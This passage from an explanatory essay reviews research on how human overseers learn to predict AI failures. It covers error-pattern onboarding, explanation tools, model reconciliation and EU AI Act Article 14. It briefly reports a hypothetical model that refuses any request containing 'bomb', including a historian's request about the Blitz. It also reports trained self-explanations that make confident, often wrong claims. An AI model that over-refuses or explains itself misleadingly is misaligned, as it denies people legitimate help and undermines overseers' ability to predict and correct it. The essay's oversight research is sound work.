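error ratio = failures that fit the pattern / successes that fit the pattern

Suppose the coding agent has failed 40 of 200 jobs. The pattern "more than eleven matches" fits 12 failures and 3 successes, so it covers 30% of the failures and has an error ratio of 4. The pattern "large program" fits 36 failures and 84 successes, so it covers 90% of the failures but has an error ratio of only 0.43. A reviewer who kept the agent away from large programs would lose 84 successes to avoid 36 failures.

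Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model fails at least one such question in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five of these patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A model that fails less often will tend to have fewer patterns above a fixed threshold, but this still limits onboarding, because teaching GPT-4o's one pattern would leave out nearly nine-tenths of its errors. Lowering the threshold would cover more errors but also add more warnings about questions the model gets right.

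They then found two likely reasons for the failure on exam questions. The program that Mozannar and colleagues had used was mediocre at describing known failure patterns, with an average match of 3.25 out of 5 at best. The test was also unsuitable, because someone who has learned that GPT-3.5 is weak at a subject can predict its mistake perfectly and still answer wrong if she doesn't know the subject herself.

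Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the exam study with 20 people and scored them on whether they could tell when the AI would be wrong. After teaching, 18 of the 20 did better, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). Predicting failures is more relevant to oversight than accuracy on the questions, because an overseer who expects a failure can refuse the job or give it to a specialist. But participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, and the study had no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the questions. Participants got worse in four subject areas. Their accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the rules to questions the rules did not fit.

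### Explanation tools

Unlike onboarding, which teaches people about a system in general, explanation tools deal with one output at a time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five such tools helped 32 trained undergraduates predict a classifier's answers. One classifier judged whether a film review was positive, and the other used personal data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants predicted the classifier's answers to new cases or to altered versions of old ones, first without explanations and then with them. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so participants could not do well just by knowing the right answer.

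Only two gains were statistically reliable. A tool called LIME, which approximates the classifier near one case with a simple weighted sum of features, improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points. A tool that showed the most similar example the classifier had learned improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points. The paper reports 20 comparisons, which partly overlap, and about one in 20 would look reliable by chance alone. The other tools could also have had effects that the study had too few participants to detect.

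Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the classifier had reached its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher then predicted the classifier's answers more accurately. Explanations that combined several tools got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

People have an illusion of understanding when an explanation increases their sense of understanding more than their ability to predict. In Hong and Roth's experiment, for example, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. A language model's explanations are probably more likely to create this illusion than LIME's lists of weights, because they are fluent and easy to follow. If so, an overseer who reads them every day without checking outcomes could become steadily more confident in a mental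 model that isn't improving. This would also explain why Berger and colleagues found the worst results where people had explanations but no feedback.

Training a model to explain itself better does not reliably improve predictions of its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two language models in this way and had five other models predict their behaviour. The explanations did not help before training. Afterwards, they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

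AI predictors are cheaper than people, but they may be a poor guide to how well people would predict. In Hong and Roth's study, an AI judge and the human participants made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that AI predictors can predict the answer without using the explanation.

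### Correcting only the beliefs that matter

An agent may plan to convert a copy of a database and then swap it in, while the reviewer expects it to convert the records in place. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a good plan can look inexplicable because the observer's estimate of the system's model differs from the real one. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a remedy called model reconciliation, in which the system explains its plan by correcting the observer's beliefs that make the plan look wrong.

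The system's plan is the best one according to its own model of the task, but the person may believe the system has a different model. An explanation is a set of corrections to what the person believes about the system's model. Once the person accepts them, the plan is also the best one according to the model they believe the system has. A follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), calls the smallest set of corrections that achieves this a minimally complete explanation.

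In the database example, the reviewer thinks converting in place takes 30 minutes and converting a copy takes 50. She doesn't know that converting in place would force the agent to rebuild the search index, which adds 40 minutes, or that the disk is slow, which adds 10 minutes to making a copy. The table shows what she would expect after learning each fact.

| Facts she has learned | In place | Copy | Faster plan |
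|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 min | 50 min | In place |
| Slow disk only | 30 min | 60 min | In place |
| Search index only | 70 min | 50 min | Copy |
| Both | 70 min | 60 min | Copy |

The agent only has to mention the search index. The disk is also slow, but telling her that would not help make the plan look sensible and would waste her attention.

However, the smallest explanation for this job may leave the reviewer with a belief that makes her next prediction wrong. Suppose the next database is the same except that rebuilding its index takes 25 minutes. Converting in place would then take 55 minutes and converting a copy 60, so the agent should convert in place. But the reviewer still thinks converting a copy takes 50 minutes, so she will expect the agent to convert a copy.

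The method also assumes that the system has an accurate model of the person's beliefs. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops this assumption by using a dialogue in which the system offers an explanation, the person responds, and the system infers her beliefs from the response. A harder problem is that this research concerns planning programs, which store their facts and costs explicitly. A language model has no such list to compare with the reviewer's. It could write a correction, but the fact it mentions might not be what led it to choose the plan. Like the intentional stance, the method works only if the reviewer can find the best plan herself once she has the facts.

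### Making systems easier to predict

The agent could instead convert the records in place, as the reviewer expects. This would take ten minutes longer but need no explanation. Developers face the same choice on a larger scale. For example, they can penalise an updated model for failing at tasks the old version got right, so that what users have learned about the model stays true.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests training language models on how well their explanations help an outside observer, which could be a person or another program, predict what they do on related requests. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If this explanation is accurate, a safety evaluator knows exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. Someone would still have to fix the policy, because the model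 would refuse to help a historian write about the Blitz and would answer a dangerous question that avoided the word.

### Choosing overseers

Some people may be better at anticipating AI systems to begin with. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed how 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without an AI's help. They found that skill at working with an AI was distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to other people's perspectives did better with the AI, but no better by themselves. They also report that even moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking affected the quality of the AI's responses.

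The study does not yet support using a test of mindreading to choose overseers. Its participants solved problems together with an AI, where it helps to notice what the AI has not been told and to supply it. The same habit would help the reviewer write better instructions. But approving or stopping an agent's work also requires her to doubt output that looks right, which the study did not test. Someone who reads people well might even be quicker to see human motives in a system that lacks them. An employer could test candidates more directly by giving them a sample of the system's past jobs, asking how likely each was to succeed, and scoring their answers for calibration and discrimination.

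### What the EU AI Act asks overseers to understand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, remain aware that people tend to rely on such output too much, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

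The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The experiments suggest that people can learn some of what the article requires. Participants learned where one unchanging system failed at one kind of task. Researchers had found those failures beforehand, and they tested participants in the same session. They did not test whether participants remembered the lessons months later or could adapt them after an update. They also did not test whether awareness of over-reliance makes people rely on a system less. Gaube and colleagues warn that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees meaningful understanding, so overseers may still be unable to predict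 a system even if its provider supplies both.

Article 14 does not set a test of whether overseers understand the system. A provider could create one by asking overseers to predict the system's results on cases they have not seen, and could repeat it after each major update. A hospital or an employer would then know how often its overseers correctly predict the system's failures, which it cannot learn from their signed statements that they have read the manual.
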